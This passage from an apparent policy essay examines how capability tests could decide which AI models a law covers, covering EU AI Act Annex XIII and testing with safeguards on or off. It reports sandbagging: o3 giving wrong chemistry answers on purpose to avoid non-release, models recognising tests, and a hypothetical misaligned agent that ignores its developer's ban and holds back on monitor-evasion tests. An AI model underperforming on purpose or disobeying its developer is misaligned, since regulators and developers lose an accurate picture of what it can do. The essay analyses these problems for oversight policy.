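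Loss figures from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. In the example above, the three logarithms add up to 2.52. If another model found the sentence equally hard to predict but split it into five tokens, its loss would be 2.52 / 5, or 0.50, and it would look much more capable. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are not difficult.

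The choice of test text is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI uses its own code because it knows the code is not on the internet, as its staff explain in an interview excerpted in *GPT 4.5*. That also means nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. A regulator could write its own secret test text and have an inspector run it at each company, but it would need new text once developers had seen it.

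Kaplan would add three measurements: the finished model's ability, its ability to evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. For a law's scope test, this is better than perplexity alone, because people use finished models, and o3 was plainly more capable than GPT-4o. But alignment can affect the results, because a finished model can refuse to answer a test question. Perplexity doesn't have this problem, since it is calculated from a base model's loss, which doesn't depend on willingness to help.

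### Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act has included a capability test since 2024. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII.

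| Criterion in Annex XIII | Would the two freight agents differ? |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | No |
| Quality or size of the training data | Slightly, since the misaligned copy's data contained a mistake |
| Training compute, or stand-ins such as cost and energy | No |
| Types of input and output | No |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Not in ability, but perhaps in test scores |
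| Reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed from 10,000 registered business users | Perhaps, if the aligned copy sold better |
| Number of registered end users | Perhaps, for the same reason |

The Commission could use this power to designate a low-compute model, such as the distilled student that finished at 3.2 × 10^24 operations, if it matched the best models in tests.

The Act does not weight the criteria, so a provider cannot work out the Commission's decision in advance, as it can with a compute threshold. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only with new reasons and no earlier than six months after the decision. The advantage for the Commission is that the test still works when training methods change.

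Annex XIII's mention of autonomy gives the aligned copy's provider little basis for argument, because the annex lists it among the things that evaluations of *capability* should consider, and the two copies are equally capable of working alone. The criteria on users could even count against the aligned copy, because businesses would rather buy an agent that does what they ask. If 12,000 businesses registered for the aligned copy and 300 for the other, only the aligned copy's popularity would count against it under Annex XIII.

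### Safeguards on or off

Suppose a law covers any agent that can correctly answer at least half of 100 questions about getting dangerous cargo past customs inspectors. Both freight agents know enough to answer 80 correctly, but their developer has forbidden them to help smugglers. The misaligned copy ignores the ban and scores 80. The aligned copy refuses 90 questions and gets 8 of the other 10 right.

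A law that used these results would cover only the misaligned copy. Alignment would have taken the other copy out of the law's scope, which was the original worry, even though both copies have the same knowledge. If the testers removed the refusals first, both copies would score 80 and the law would cover both.

There is a case for measuring capability with the safeguards on, because customers use the agent as the developer sells it, and an agent that refuses to help smugglers is less dangerous to the public than one that agrees. The EU's new ban on generators of sexual images similarly takes into account whether a general image generator has reasonable safeguards.

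However, a score of 8 is only as reliable as the model's refusals, and the Llama 2 experiment showed how cheaply someone with the weights can remove them. Statutes that refer to a model's capacity, such as S. 2938, also point towards testing with safeguards off, as does industry practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes safety frameworks in which companies name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, then ask whether their safeguards are good enough.

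Lawmakers would do best to follow the same order. A test with safeguards off would determine whether the law covers a model, and a second test with them on would help determine what else the developer must do. The aligned copy would be covered, but its score of 8 on the second test would count in its favour. Its developer might have to protect the weights from theft and watch for new ways around the refusals, while the other developer would have to fix its agent before selling it.

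Safeguards can be hard to turn off. A developer can disconnect an external filter, but refusal training changes the model's own weights. To test the model without refusals, testers need either a version that the developer never trained to refuse or time to train the refusals away. If the law left this work to the developer without setting a standard, a weak attempt would produce a low score that benefits the developer.

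Some safety measures remove ability. If a developer leaves all material about nerve agents out of the training data, the model may be unable to answer questions about them whether its safeguards are on or off. A capability test should rate that model as less capable, provided that nobody can easily restore the knowledge. The same applies to a misaligned model trained on the same filtered data.

### Models that do badly on purpose

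Alignment can also raise a score. One of Kaplan's proposed tests is whether a model can evade its monitors. An aligned agent will try its hardest when testers tell it to, because it follows legitimate instructions. A misaligned agent might hold back if a low score let it keep working as before. Removing its refusals would not reveal its ability, since it never openly refused. The law could then cover the aligned agent but not an equally capable misaligned one.

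Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, described experiments in which OpenAI's o3 read that a model would not be released if it scored too high in chemistry. In some runs it then gave wrong answers on purpose. The researchers had designed the situation to encourage sandbagging, so the results show that it is possible but not how common it would be in an official test.

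To behave differently in tests, a model has to recognise them, and current models often can. Leading models distinguished test conversations from real ones much better than chance in other experiments in 2025. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluation and training as their loss falls.

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its investigation of a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their behavior may have improved, or they may have become better at recognizing tests. The investigation concerned conduct, but a regulator would face the same doubt about a low score for ability. The regulator could not rely on models to say when they suspect a test, since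 Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed that it was in one without saying so.

Testers are not yet good at detecting sandbagging. In an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025, one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training a model on a correct example of the task brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved some models that had not been hiding any, so a higher score after training did not prove sandbagging.

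This problem is smaller than it looks for a scope test, because the regulator needs to know what the model can do and doesn't have to prove why the first score was low. If an agent scores 35% at first and 80% after seeing a few worked examples, the law can use the 80%. A developer might object that the testers had taught the agent something new, but if a few examples are enough to teach it, a customer could do the same.

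Perplexity could also help here. If loss roughly indicates the least a model should be able to do, a finished model that scores far below its developer's earlier models with the same loss warrants further examination. The comparison would have to stay within one company because companies use different tokens and test text, and it could miss a model in which only a narrow skill, such as hacking, was hidden.

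### Developers who don't want to know

A developer can also get a low score by testing the model badly. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of completing a difficult task on each independent try, and the law covers agents that complete at least half of such tasks. With one try per task, the agent completes 30% of them, so the law doesn't cover it. With five tries per task, it completes 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, so the law does. Better tools or more time could make a similar difference. A capability threshold therefore means little unless the law or a regulator also specifies how thorough the testing must be.

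The developer might skip the tests. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission when its model has high-impact capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies". If a model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, a provider that never looked for such capabilities could argue that it had nothing to report. The Act does require the provider to document its testing, but only providers of models with systemic risk are explicitly required to evaluate them and test them adversarially.

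A law based on measured capability can reward developers for not knowing what their systems can do. A careful developer would find dangerous abilities and take on expensive duties, while the law would not cover a careless rival with the same model. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned that such rules depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to fill that role.

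One remedy is to have outsiders run the tests. Kaplan proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies to examine models before release. Kanchwala writes in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also supported independent auditors in September 2026, though Altman's November essay with Brockman names none. The EU's AI Office can already evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. Outsiders have less reason to test gently, as long as the developer can't choose them or stop hiring them after a bad result. But they still need the developer's help to remove safeguards, and an office with a small staff can't examine every model on the market.

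A duty to test would reach more of them, but it needs a trigger that a developer can't avoid knowing about. Ability can't be the trigger, because the tests are meant to reveal it, but training compute would work. A law could require tests of every general-purpose model above, say, 10^24 operations and reserve the heavier duties for models that do well in them. This is close to Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter, but with a lower threshold to catch efficient models. The tests could follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories agree to use up-to-date methods of drawing out a model's abilities and to reduce the risk of sandbagging. At present those commitments apply only to models already classified as having systemic risk.

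The law could also presume that an untested or badly tested model is above the capability threshold until its developer proves otherwise. If full compliance costs $5 million a year and proper tests cost $200,000, a developer that thinks its model is below the threshold would pay for the tests to avoid the cost of compliance. Without the presumption, it would save $200,000 by skipping them.

Such a presumption could be unfair if the developer had to prove that its model lacks every dangerous ability, because no number of failed attempts to elicit an ability can prove that it is absent. The law should instead let the developer rebut the presumption by having outsiders run a published procedure, with secret questions and the safeguards off. A small company whose agent scored 20% under that procedure would be free of the heavier duties until it changed the agent substantially or the regulator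 found a better way to test it. The developer of the aligned copy could not use the agent's refusals as proof of inability, but it would have a practical advantage over the other developer because its agent would cooperate with the test.
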